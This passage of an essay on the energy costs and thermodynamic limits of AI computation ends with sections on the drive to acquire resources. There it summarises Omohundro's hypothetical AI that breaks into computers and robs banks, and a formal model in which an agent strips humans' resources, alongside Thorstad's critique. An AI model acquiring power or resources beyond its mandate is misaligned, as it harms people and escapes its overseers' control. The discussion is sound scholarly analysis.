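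The Landauer benchmark for all of this AI computing is about 500 watts. With data-centre overhead, an H100 at its peak rate uses 1.7 picojoules per operation, so 18 gigawatts could power about 10²² operations per second. At the Landauer limit, erasing 16 bits per operation would take about 470 watts. The estimate is rough because chips differ and seldom run at their peak rate, but no reasonable correction would bring it near a gigawatt.

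S&P Global gives a higher estimate of actual use in 2025, 788 terawatt-hours. Our World in Data attributes 150 to 200 of the extra 303 terawatt-hours to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA excludes, and much of the remainder probably reflects different methods. For AI alone, Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. This is consistent with the 18-gigawatt average because it assumes all the chips run at maximum power and refers to the end of a year of rapid growth.

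Most of AI's electricity probably goes into running models rather than training them. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a large model from 2025, took about 0.31 terawatt-hours. According to Our World in Data, that is 0.2 per cent of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used that year.

Data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 despite better chips, and those that focus on AI used 50 per cent more. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts, with use by AI-focused centres tripling by then. Shortages of grid connections, memory chips and other equipment make much faster growth less likely before 2030, though the agency considers it more plausible afterwards.

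According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If their efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, the power they need still grows about 1.8-fold a year. *Photons = Tokens* argues that efficiency drives some of the demand, because cheaper tokens make new uses affordable, such as processing documents in bulk or generating code continuously, much as Watt's more efficient steam engine increased the use of coal. This fits the IEA's figures, in which the energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year while total use has risen, but those figures don't establish how much of the growth would have happened without the efficiency gains.

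### How far can conventional chips improve?

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the energy per operation from about 100 joules in the 1940s to picojoules today. It predicts that improvement will slow as conventional chips approach a floor of around 100 femtojoules, or 10⁻¹³ joules, per operation. But Rubin's 4-bit operations already take 50 to 70 femtojoules at the peak rate, so that floor can't be a hard limit for all kinds of operation.

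Ho and colleagues estimate the limit from the parts of the chip. Their formula for the energy of a 4-bit operation is

E = QN + cLNV².

The first term is for transistors, with Q the energy per switch and N the number of switches. The second is for wires, with c the capacitance per metre, L the length of wire per switch and V the voltage. They give each quantity a range of plausible limits:

- Q is between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or about 10 to 350 times the Landauer floor.
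- N is between 30, for a very lean multiplier, and 3,000, for one with more control circuitry.
- L is between 12.5 and 190 nanometres, depending on how small transistors can get.
- V is between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, and c is between a tenth of today's value and the same as today's.

Drawing many random combinations from these ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, because a simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. A 16-bit operation would then take 16 times as much energy, or 3.4 femtojoules. That is about 207 times more efficient than the H100 but still 75,000 times the Landauer floor.

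Their summary of the work puts the remaining improvement at 50 to 1,000 times, roughly one standard deviation on either side of the central estimate. The model mainly covers the wires inside the arithmetic unit, not the long ones to memory, so an AI system limited by memory traffic could gain much less than its multipliers do. But the estimate also excludes several technologies that might do better, including reversible logic, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory.

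At 40 per cent a year, a 207-fold improvement takes about 16 years. The range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold takes 12 to 21 years. Conventional chips would reach their limit between about 2034 and 2043, counting from the H100's introduction in 2022.

Progress at a fixed precision has recently been slower than that. Improving by 40 per cent a year for four years would have made Rubin almost four times as efficient as the H100, but its specifications suggest it is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient for 16-bit operations. Much of the gain came instead from lower precision, as Rubin performs 4-bit operations nearly nine times as fast as 16-bit ones. Designers can't keep lowering precision for long, because a number needs at least one bit.

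Electricity has also been too cheap to give buyers much reason to pay for efficiency. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 at full power for five years would cost about $3,000 at 2023 prices, while the chip cost about $30,000. A company could save energy by running its chips more slowly at a lower voltage, but it would need more chips to do the same work.

Energy would still constrain very large computations even if conventional chips reached their efficiency limit. With 5 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly the world's primary energy use in 2021, such chips could perform about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations. That is about ten billion times as many operations as OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

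### Reversible computing

Adiabatic circuits can return to the power supply energy that a conventional chip loses when it discharges a wire. They raise and lower the supply voltage gradually, which keeps the voltage across each transistor small while current flows through it. Charging a wire ten times more slowly produces about a tenth as much heat, so *RENESIS* (2026) describes the method as trading speed for energy roughly one for one. The experiments on erasing a single bit showed the same inverse relation with time.

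To avoid erasing information as well, the circuit must use reversible logic. It has to carry extra data from step to step and later undo intermediate results, which takes more wires and operations. *RENESIS* is a design tool that converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible one and uses an energy model to compare this overhead with the energy recovered. It suits repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy. Slower operation is still a problem when hardware is much more expensive than electricity, since it takes ten copies of a circuit running at a tenth of the speed to do the same work in the same time.

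Vaire Computing has built a test chip called Ice River that combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit that stores and returns energy in each clock cycle. The chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a set of capacitors. If the factor is ordinary energy use divided by actual use, 1.41 means a saving of 29 per cent, close to the Science News figure.

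That is about what conventional chips gain in a year, and the test was modest. Vaire's Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. Vaire is aiming for competitive performance and size as well as lower energy use in a second chip. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (September 2026) called Vaire's component promising but said that more demonstrators had to follow.

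Physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem have come much closer to the floor, but with a single memory element rather than a working computer. It stores a bit in the position of a tiny whirlpool of current, which can rest in either of two places in a superconducting film. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* reports an estimate of five times the Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvin. The researchers measured the energy lost as they moved the whirlpool back and forth, then used simulations to estimate the energy for an actual erasure. One of the paper's three reviewers rejected the claim that the researchers had measured work.

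The estimate leaves out refrigeration. The Landauer floor at 4.2 kelvin is 71 times lower than at 300 kelvin, but even an ideal refrigerator needs 70 joules of work to remove each joule of heat at that temperature. Including this work raises the total to five times the room-temperature floor, and real refrigerators need several times more work than ideal ones. If the simulations are right, the bit is still far more efficient than a transistor, though its low temperature is not the reason.

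### Thermodynamic computing

Conventional chips use enough energy per bit that thermal noise has little effect. Thermodynamic computers instead let noise move their components, and engineers choose the forces between the components so that the random motion produces the answer. This approach suits AI programs that have to draw random samples.

The hardware is still small. Tkachenko cites a working eight-cell analogue processor that can draw samples and invert matrices. Most of the large energy savings researchers report come from simulations. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (Whitelam, 2025) simulates a device with 74 fluctuating units that learns to recognise handwritten digits. The device copies an ordinary neural network by adjusting the forces between its units, and identifies 92 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 97.3 per cent for the network.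 Whitelam estimates that a physical version would use less than a ten-millionth of the energy of the digital network.

The company Extropic and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology project a smaller saving, up to 10,000-fold, for a design made entirely of transistors. The projection comes from simulations of an image task, and a commercial chip seems years away, according to IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026). Tkachenko estimates that each random update in the design uses about 2 femtojoules, roughly 50,000 times Tkachenko's minimum for moving one coordinate reliably. Digital chips use about ten million times their Landauer benchmark. The two ratios use different minimums, so they don't show that the design is 200 times more efficient than a digital chip at the same task.

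A complete machine also has to store its data, convert it between digital and analogue form, and control and read the device. Tkachenko notes that these tasks use most of the energy in real machines today. They would limit the benefit of even a perfect thermodynamic processor. If arithmetic took 90 per cent of a system's energy and became 10,000 times more efficient, while everything else stayed the same, the system would still use about a tenth as much energy as before.

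## How much of an AI system's energy could be the price of steering?

Steering accounts for roughly one part in 10²⁰ of the energy that an AI system uses. An agent task that fixes a million bits of output has a steering floor of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, while current systems use around 180,000 joules on it. Nearly all of that energy goes into the controller's computation, which includes finding an output that works. Unlike the floor, the energy for this search can become very large as the target narrows. Blind search takes energy in proportion to 1/f, where f is the fraction of possible outputs that work. Systems that have learned where to look, or that can check their progress, need far less.

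### Energy per task

A short text query takes about 0.3 watt-hours. Google reports a median of 0.24 watt-hours for its Gemini assistant. That figure covers the AI chips (58 per cent of the total), the rest of the server, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and the building's cooling and power losses. OpenAI's chief executive gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query without explaining what that covered. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 estimates of the energy that AI tasks use and adjusts them to cover servers and buildings but not idle machines. Its median for a short answer is 0.34 watt-hours.

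These figures leave out training. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy spent developing the model.

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so it produces many more tokens. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, simulated large models running on busy H100 servers. The median energy was 0.31 watt-hours for ordinary queries (typically 300 tokens of output) and 3.9 watt-hours for long ones (typically 5,000). Both figures include the whole server and the building's overhead. Bahi's figure for a reasoning answer is 4.7 watt-hours, but nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modelling study.

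An AI agent calls a language model repeatedly, uses tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and acts on the results. The IEA (2026) estimates that an agent task uses 50 watt-hours with reasoning and 1.1 watt-hours without. Each task involves four to six calls to the model, and the figures cover only the AI chips. Ritchie calculates that including the rest of the data centre could raise the 50 watt-hours to as much as 100. The IEA scaled its figures up from benchmark tests of an open model with 70 billion weights, and presents them as order-of-magnitude estimates.

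Longer agent tasks can use more. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his logs from Claude Code, a coding agent. The 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model. Each prompt used about 150 watt-hours (range 60 to 290). The token counts are exact, but the energy per token is an estimate. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, also used token logs and estimated about 41 watt-hours for a median session, which can contain many prompts. *AgentStop* (2026) reports about 3 watt-hours for each failed attempt at a software task by a model small enough to run on a consumer device.

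### A million bits for 180,000 joules

Suppose an agent has to set a million random bits of memory to one particular pattern, and uses the IEA's 50 watt-hours to do it. A million bits is 125 kilobytes, or about 125,000 characters of plain text.

1. The steering floor at 300 kelvin is 10⁶ × kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.
2. Fifty watt-hours is 180,000 joules.
3. The agent therefore uses 6 × 10¹⁹ times the floor.

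A million bits is a high estimate. Hausfather's average prompt led the model to process 2.9 million tokens, but only about 0.4 per cent of those, or roughly 12,000, were output. At 17 bits each, they contain about 200,000 bits. The agent also doesn't have to get every bit right, because many programs would do the same job.

| Task | Energy used | Output bits | Multiple of the steering floor |
|---|---|---|---|
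| Short answer, 300 tokens (Oviedo and colleagues) | 0.31 Wh (1,100 J) | 5,100 | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Reasoning response, 5,000 tokens (Oviedo and colleagues) | 3.9 Wh (14,000 J) | 85,000 | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Agent task (IEA) | 50 Wh (180,000 J) | 1,000,000 (assumed) | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Coding-agent prompt (The Climate Brink) | 150 Wh (540,000 J) | 200,000 | 9 × 10²⁰ |

The 5,000 tokens counted for the reasoning response include the model's working. If the answer takes up only 300 of them, counting the answer alone raises the multiple to about 10²¹.

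### How far the assumptions would have to move

The floor would reach 1 per cent of the agent's 180,000 joules only if the task fixed 6 × 10²³ bits, enough to fill 78 billion one-terabyte drives.

Alternatively, if the output stayed at a million bits, the agent's energy use would have to fall by a factor of 6 × 10¹⁷. Google reported that the energy for its median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which is less than a tenth of the required reduction on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the IEA's figure to include the whole data centre, or replacing it with *AgentStop*'s 3 watt-hours, makes hardly any difference on that scale.

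Disturbances could raise the floor, because the agent might have to hold its output in place as well as produce it. If the task lasts ten minutes and noise flips each of the million bits once a second, holding every bit at 99.9 per cent reliability takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ joules in total. This is 6,000 times the floor for setting the bits once, but only one part in 10¹⁶ of the energy used. For the floor to reach 1 per cent of the energy used, noise would have to flip each bit about 10¹⁴ times a second, roughly ten times as fast as atoms vibrate in a solid.

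An agent that uses 180,000 joules in ten minutes draws 300 watts. One per cent of that is 3 watts, which corresponds to a disturbance entropy rate of 7 × 10²⁰ nats per second. Bulk matter can gain entropy that fast, as it does in a household freezer. But if an agent ran a freezer, the compressor's electricity would supply the minimum energy the freezer needs, and the energy used by the agent's chips would be extra.

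Counting every erasure in the model's arithmetic would raise the share only to about one part in 10⁸. That arithmetic isn't part of the steering floor, but its energy matters if no other way of finding the right output uses less energy.

### The cost of finding the target

Specifying a narrow target takes little energy, but finding an action that reaches it may take a lot. If a fraction f of the possible actions would succeed, a system that tries actions at random and tests each one needs 1/f trials on average. When the test reveals only whether an action succeeded, trying the actions in a different order doesn't help much.

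Each time the target becomes ten times narrower, the steering floor rises by kT ln 10, while the energy for blind search rises tenfold. If each trial is a short answer from a language model, at 0.31 watt-hours, blind search uses an average of 310 watt-hours to hit a target that contains one answer in a thousand, 310 kilowatt-hours for one in a million, and 310 terawatt-hours for one in 10¹⁵. The last figure is twice the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. That target has a narrowness of 50 bits, about as many as it takes to specify three tokens, and a steering floor of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

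A reversible computer could in principle run each trial while releasing almost no heat, so the 310 terawatt-hours is not a thermodynamic minimum. The computer would still have to run 10¹⁵ trials, which would take a great deal of time or hardware. Existing machines use energy on every trial, so their total energy use grows with the number of trials.

### Best-of-n sampling

AI developers use a mild form of blind search called best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n separate answers to the same prompt, a scoring program rates them, and the system keeps the highest-rated one. The relative entropy between the chosen answers and the model's ordinary ones measures how much selection this achieves. It can be worked out in three steps:

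1. Give each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of ordinary answers that score no higher. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank, so its probability density is 1.
2. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the best answer's rank is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹.
3. The relative entropy is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the chosen answers. The average of ln u for them is −1/n, so the result is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

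For 1,000 samples this gives 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. Thermodynamically, that much selection requires 5.9 kT, or 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Writing 1,000 short answers takes 310 watt-hours, or 1.1 million joules, not counting the energy to score them. Going from 1,000 samples to 10,000 adds only 2.3 nats but takes ten times the energy.

The formula is an upper limit, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved after several earlier papers had treated it as exact. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with only two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Drawing more samples makes the good answer almost certain, but the amount of selection never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

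The formula is nearly exact when each possible answer is very unlikely, as with long texts. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where n is the number of samples and δ is the probability of the most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error for 1,000 samples is at most 0.002 nats.

They also prove that an answer chosen from n samples beats an ordinary one at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit is 91 per cent for 10 samples and 99.9 per cent for 1,000, so the first few samples bring most of the improvement. But if only one answer in a thousand is correct, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 samples contain no correct answer for the scoring program to choose.

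### How learning reduces the search

There are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Even if 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them were good answers to some question, a program choosing tokens at random would need about 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts to find one. A trained language model often succeeds on the first attempt because training has made good answers much more probable. They are still only one in 10⁵⁰⁰ of all possible sequences, but they may make up half of what the model is likely to write.

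Training can also replace best-of-n sampling. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares the best of e^Δ samples with a model trained to score as highly as possible while staying within Δ nats of the original model. The sampling method also stays within Δ nats, so the ideal trained model scores at least as well on average. For Δ = 6.9, sampling requires about 1,000 answers per question, while the trained model needs only one. Real training may fall short of this ideal, and it also uses energy.

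That is a lot of energy, but a developer uses it once and every later query benefits. Training Grok 4 used 0.31 terawatt-hours, which would be enough to generate 10¹² short answers or to find a single 40-bit target by blind search. Ostrovsky notes that companies use several times as much computing power on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. If the true total were ten times higher, it would be enough to find one 43-bit target by blind search.

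### How working in steps reduces the search

Suppose a task has ten choices with ten options each, and only one sequence works. Blind search for the whole sequence takes up to 10¹⁰ trials. If the system can check each choice before making the next, it needs at most 100. A combination lock is easy to open for the same reason if each wheel clicks at the right number.

In one version of best-of-n sampling, the system scores several candidates for each block of text and continues from the best one. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally gives results similar to those of standard best-of-n sampling with about a tenth as many samples.

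Agents also work in steps, and each step adds to what the model has to read. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) finds that the energy grows as the number of steps raised to a power between 1 and 2, so doubling the steps multiplies an agent's energy by two to four. The power is higher when each call has to process the whole history of the task again. This rereading can account for most of the tokens, as in Hausfather's logs, where 96 per cent came from the agent's own stored context. By contrast, in the example with ten choices, doubling the number of choices raises the trials for blind search from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰.

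These savings depend on reliable checks. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticises its own answer and tries again. With models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, both did worse than taking a majority vote among independent answers when each method could generate the same total number of tokens. Small models may be bad at detecting their own mistakes. Coding agents have an advantage because they can test a program by running it.

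### Accuracy against energy

In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) ran 86 models on seven benchmarks and measured the energy the AI chips used. Some of the models can answer with or without reasoning, which allowed 44 comparisons on the same weights and hardware. Reasoning multiplied the energy by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100.

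The benefit varied widely between model families. Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while Qwen models lost 0.7. This is partly because each benchmark limited answer length, and reasoning models more often ran out of space before finishing.

Raising the limit for four reasoning models improved their scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, by 7 to 25 points and took up to 6.1 times as much energy. In the last doubling of the limit, one model used 1 watt-hour for each extra point and another model used 239. Tokens near the end of a long response took two to five times as much energy as those near the start. A long response fills more of the chip's memory, so the chip can serve fewer users at once while drawing nearly the same power.

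In other tests, reasoning was sometimes the most energy-efficient way to improve accuracy and sometimes not. In *The Energy Cost of Reasoning* (2025), reasoning raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics by 34.3 per cent. Switching to a model with almost five times as many weights used similar energy but raised accuracy by only 4.8 per cent. On coding, the two changes improved accuracy about equally, but switching models cut energy use per query by 40 per cent, while reasoning raised it by 57 per cent. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) likewise found that using a larger Llama model gave a better trade-off between accuracy and energy than prompting a smaller one to reason step by step.

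More elaborate agents generally use more energy too, with mixed results. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared several configurations on software tasks. The simplest used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware, and the multi-agent one never did. The multi-agent configuration was the most accurate at finding security vulnerabilities, but it used much more energy than the simpler ones.

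### Narrow targets and hard problems

None of these tests varied target narrowness directly. The AIME comes closest to holding it fixed. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so each question has the same narrowness, about 10 bits, and the same steering floor, 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Yang and Armour found that, for models that scored above 80 per cent, the chips used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer, depending on the model and hardware. Target narrowness can't explain that 33-fold difference.

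Blind search would not help with an AIME question either. A computer could list all 1,000 possible answers using almost no energy, but it could not tell which was right without solving the problem. The energy goes into solving it, and the amount depends on how hard the problem is and how well the model has learned to solve such problems.

In practice, then, the controller's computation is the part of the energy use that can grow steeply as the target narrows, and only when the controller lacks information about where the target is. Copying a million-bit file reaches a target that is one of 2 to the power 1,000,000 possibilities. At 5 picojoules per bit for each memory access, reading the file and writing the copy takes about 10⁻⁵ joules, and each extra bit adds about 10⁻¹¹ joules. A secret 80-bit key is a much wider target, but if each guess takes 1,000 operations on an H100, finding the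 key by guessing takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ joules on average, or 0.12 terawatt-hours, and each extra bit doubles that energy.

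## Does physics give a steering system a reason to acquire more resources?

A system steering towards a target of fixed size needs only a small amount of energy to meet the thermodynamic minimum, so the minimum gives it no reason to keep acquiring more. Pressure to acquire more usually comes from goals with no upper limit, from rivals, from rare disasters, or from the computation needed to find a good plan. The minimum does affect the strategy of a civilisation that aims to do as much computing as possible over the lifetime of the universe.

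### The fixed-overhead argument

Suppose a system has to reach a target that makes up a share f of its possible states, all with the same energy, and then hold it for a time t. If h is the disturbance entropy rate in nats per second, the minimum energy is

E = kT [ln(1/f) + ht].

The first term is energy used once, and the second is a holding rate multiplied by the duration. The minimum is therefore fixed for a known duration, and once the system has secured that much energy, the second law gives it no reason to look for more.

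Stricter reliability hardly changes this when the disturbances are random jumps, since cutting the failure probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ only doubles the holding rate. At the minimum rate, the 10,000 joules in an AA battery could hold a million bits at 99.9 per cent reliability for about 11 billion years, even if disturbances flipped each bit once a second.

One objection is that a system might maximise its chance of success instead of aiming for a set level. More power would then always help a little. For a single bit with exit rate r, the lowest failure probability ε that a holding power P allows is about e^(−P/kTr), which never reaches zero. But the benefit of adding power shrinks very fast. If the bit flips once a second, each extra 10⁻²⁰ watts cuts the remaining failures tenfold.

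If using energy loses the system any value at all, there is therefore a limit to how much power is worth using. Suppose the system loses V units of value for each second the bit is wrong and c units for each joule it uses. The total loss per second, Vε + cP, is smallest when P = kTr ln[V/(ckTr)]. Making V a million times larger raises this optimal power by only 13.8 kTr, or 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ watts for this bit.

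Besides the physics, the argument thus needs the premise that acquiring energy has some downside for the system, such as effort, risk or damage to something else it values. Without any downside, a system that maximised its chance of success would take all the energy available, even for a gain too small to measure.

### Longer duration and finer control

The holding term grows in proportion to time, so a system that must hold a target forever may need unlimited energy. This pressure to acquire energy comes from the thermodynamic minimum, but it builds slowly. Holding the million bits for 100 trillion years, roughly until the last stars burn out, takes about 25 kilowatt-hours. An average American household uses 29 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ostrovsky.

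A fixed structure can often replace continuous energy use with a one-off use, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, but no structure lasts forever. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, consider how long a very advanced civilisation could preserve its data. Cooling a memory makes thermal errors rarer, but particles can still quantum tunnel through barriers. Making bits heavier and larger reduces tunnelling but doesn't eliminate it. Slow cosmological processes also erode the hardware. Even such a civilisation must sometimes use energy to correct errors, so a finite supply eventually runs out.

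Finer control of a diffusing variable also requires more power, because the minimum power needed to hold it grows as the inverse square of the target's width. For the one-micrometre bead in water, however, this law stops applying at a width of about 0.2 nanometres. The minimum at that width is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts, so the minimum for holding a trillion beads this precisely along one direction is only about 0.05 watts.

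The information a controller needs can grow without limit as its performance approaches the maximum. Leighton and colleagues analyse a device in which a laser trap holds a bead in water. When random kicks push the bead upward, the controller raises the trap to keep the gain, so the bead climbs against gravity even though the controller does no work on it on average. With settings from a real experiment, their formula shows that the controller needs at least 7,600 nats of information per second to reach 90 per cent of the maximum climbing rate, and at least 85,000 to reach 99 per cent.

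This does not give the device a reason to gather more energy. At 99 per cent of the maximum, the climb stores about 670 kT per second. If the controller uses kT for each nat of information, it consumes more than 100 times as much energy as the climb stores.

### Reserves and rivals

A system that can cope with average disturbances may still fail during an unusually large one. How much it should keep in reserve depends on how quickly disturbances become rarer as they get larger. Suppose a freezer has a backup battery, and the lengths of power cuts follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two hours. A battery that lasts 14 hours outlasts all but one in 1,000 cuts, and a battery that lasts 28 hours outlasts all but one in a million.

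The result is very different if the chance of a cut longer than t hours is 1/t. Outlasting all but one in 1,000 cuts then takes a 1,000-hour supply, and outlasting all but one in a million takes a million-hour supply, or 114 years. At the freezer's average of 40 watts, the million-hour supply is 40,000 kilowatt-hours. A system that doesn't know the distribution of cut lengths may have to allow for something like this, so not knowing can be enough to justify a large reserve.

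Part of the freezer's reserve covers the thermodynamic minimum, but most other systems would use nearly all of their reserve for actuation work, such as repairing damage or moving out of danger.

The computer scientist Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that, to protect themselves, AI systems would also have reason to harden themselves physically, store their data redundantly and spread copies across different places. If each copy has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of destruction, adding a second copy cuts the chance of losing every copy to one in a million. Here too, doubling the resources makes the loss a thousand times less likely. Dispersal helps because most damage is local, but it does nothing against a threat that reaches every copy at once.

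Rivals can look for a threat that existing protections don't stop. A barrier high enough to keep thermal noise from flipping a magnetic bit won't stop a person with a strong magnet. In Gordon Tullock's standard economic model of conflict, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Keeping the chance of losing to one in 1,000 therefore requires spending 999 times as much as the rival, and keeping it to one in a million requires spending almost a million times as much as the rival. If the rival responds by spending more, the required amount rises too.

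Here the contest creates the pressure to acquire more resources, which the system uses for actuation and computation. Omohundro notes that acquiring resources early also keeps others from using them. But some contests strongly favour the defender. Adding ten bits to a secret key, for example, offsets a thousandfold increase in the attacker's computing power.

### Larger targets and quieter surroundings

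Some goals have no upper limit, such as that of Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system that turns as much matter as it can into paperclips. The minimum energy per paperclip is not negligible, because iron has much more free energy than its ore. Producing a gram of iron takes at least about 7 kilojoules. But a system that had to make only 1,000 one-gram paperclips would need at least about 2 kilowatt-hours for the iron, and could then stop. The maximiser's demand is unlimited because of its goal, under which more paperclips are always better.

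A system can also reduce the energy it needs to hold its state by removing disturbances at their source. Better insulation does this for a freezer, and it lowers the thermodynamic minimum enough to create a noticeable incentive.

Reducing a disturbance can never save more energy than counteracting it would take. The example freezer's minimum of 7.8 watts adds up to about 1,000 kilowatt-hours over 15 years, so using more energy than that to insulate an ideal freezer could never yield a net saving. For a drone in wind, the minimum of about 10⁻¹⁸ watts adds up to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules over the same period, though the drone might still save a lot of actuation work by sheltering or landing.

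Controlling more of the surroundings reduces the minimum power needed only when the new boundary lets in less disturbance than the old one, and a larger boundary may let in more. Suppose someone cools the whole room to 255 kelvin, the same temperature as the freezer, so that no heat leaks into the freezer. Heat now leaks in through the walls of the room. If it is 295 kelvin outside, and the walls let in ten times as much heat per degree of difference as the freezer did, the minimum rises from 7.8 watts to 78.

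### The case for resource acquisition

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that AI systems with apparently harmless goals could still behave harmfully. In a later essay, Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and more money would pay for books and tutors. Unless its goal included something to the contrary, the robot would have reason to break into computers and rob banks.

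Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. Free energy is on the list because almost any activity uses it. The argument for acquiring resources would still work if steering had no thermodynamic minimum, because the chess robot would benefit from more computers.

Omohundro also proposes a "resource balance principle", under which a system should divide its resources so that a little more would be equally useful in every part. The energy used to hold a bit against thermal noise would then stop growing almost at once, because the benefit of adding more falls exponentially. Any further energy would go to parts of the system that could use it better.

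In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turn the argument into a mathematical model. An agent acts in a universe divided into regions. Its resources determine which actions it can take in each region, and those actions can use up or produce resources. The agent chooses the plan with the highest total value across all regions.

The proofs rely on the fact that extra resources add options and never remove any. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that gives back whatever resources it uses and at some point produces new ones. Building solar panels is an example, because they take energy to make but later collect more. Three results follow:

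- If the agent is indifferent to a region, taking a compatible cheap lunch there never makes its plan worse.
- If the new resources would improve the outcome elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from that region.
- If the agent does care about the region, it still extracts resources when the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's condition could matter to it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer a claim they attribute to Frank Tipler, that powerful agents would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. Plentiful resources elsewhere do not protect a region if the agent can still gain by taking what is there. The fixed-overhead argument is instead about demand, and holds that more resources would bring almost no further gain for some goals.

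In their worked example, the Bit Universe, the agent does need energy to get what it values, which is bits set to 1. It can gain a unit of energy by turning a 1 anywhere into a useless, disordered bit, and it can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the region it values has 1,000 bits set to 0, and humans live in a region it is indifferent to, with 1,000 bits set to 1. The agent turns all 1,000 of the humans' 1s into disordered bits and uses the energy to set the 1,000 bits in its own region to 1.

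An agent with a limited number of things to change needs fewer resources when each change takes less energy. If burning one bit supplied enough energy for 1,000 changes, the agent would have to burn only one bit to finish the job. In the real world, the energy needed for each change includes the energy for actuation and computation, which usually exceeds the thermodynamic minimum by many orders of magnitude.

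A system can need many resources for computation even when its target is a single object. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recall Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Any pressure to build them would come from the search for the proof, since the thermodynamic minimum energy for writing it down is tiny.

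### How far the power-seeking theorems reach

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that power-seeking theorems don't establish that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. Thorstad separates three increasingly strong claims: that resources and power would help to achieve many goals, that many agents would actually pursue them, and that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes, for example, but would not rob a bank to get it.

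In the Bit Universe, the designers presumably choose how much the agent values each region. The theorems don't imply that they would give the human region a low value. If they gave it a high value, the agent would move resources into that region instead. Thorstad accepts that designing the right goals could be difficult, but says that this needs a separate argument.

Thorstad also objects that these models combine great capability with very simple motives. An agent able to overpower humanity might understand the moral reasons against doing so. Designers could make extreme trade-offs less attractive by limiting how much value the agent can gain, making it risk-averse, or giving less weight to actions that people would probably judge catastrophic.

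A limit on value isn't enough by itself, because an agent can still use more resources to make success more certain. But the last of Benson-Tilsen and Soares' results suggests how much it can help. Suppose complete success is worth 1 to an agent and its chance of failure is ε. More resources can then raise its expected value by at most ε. If the agent values the human region at more than ε, that result gives it no reason to strip the region.

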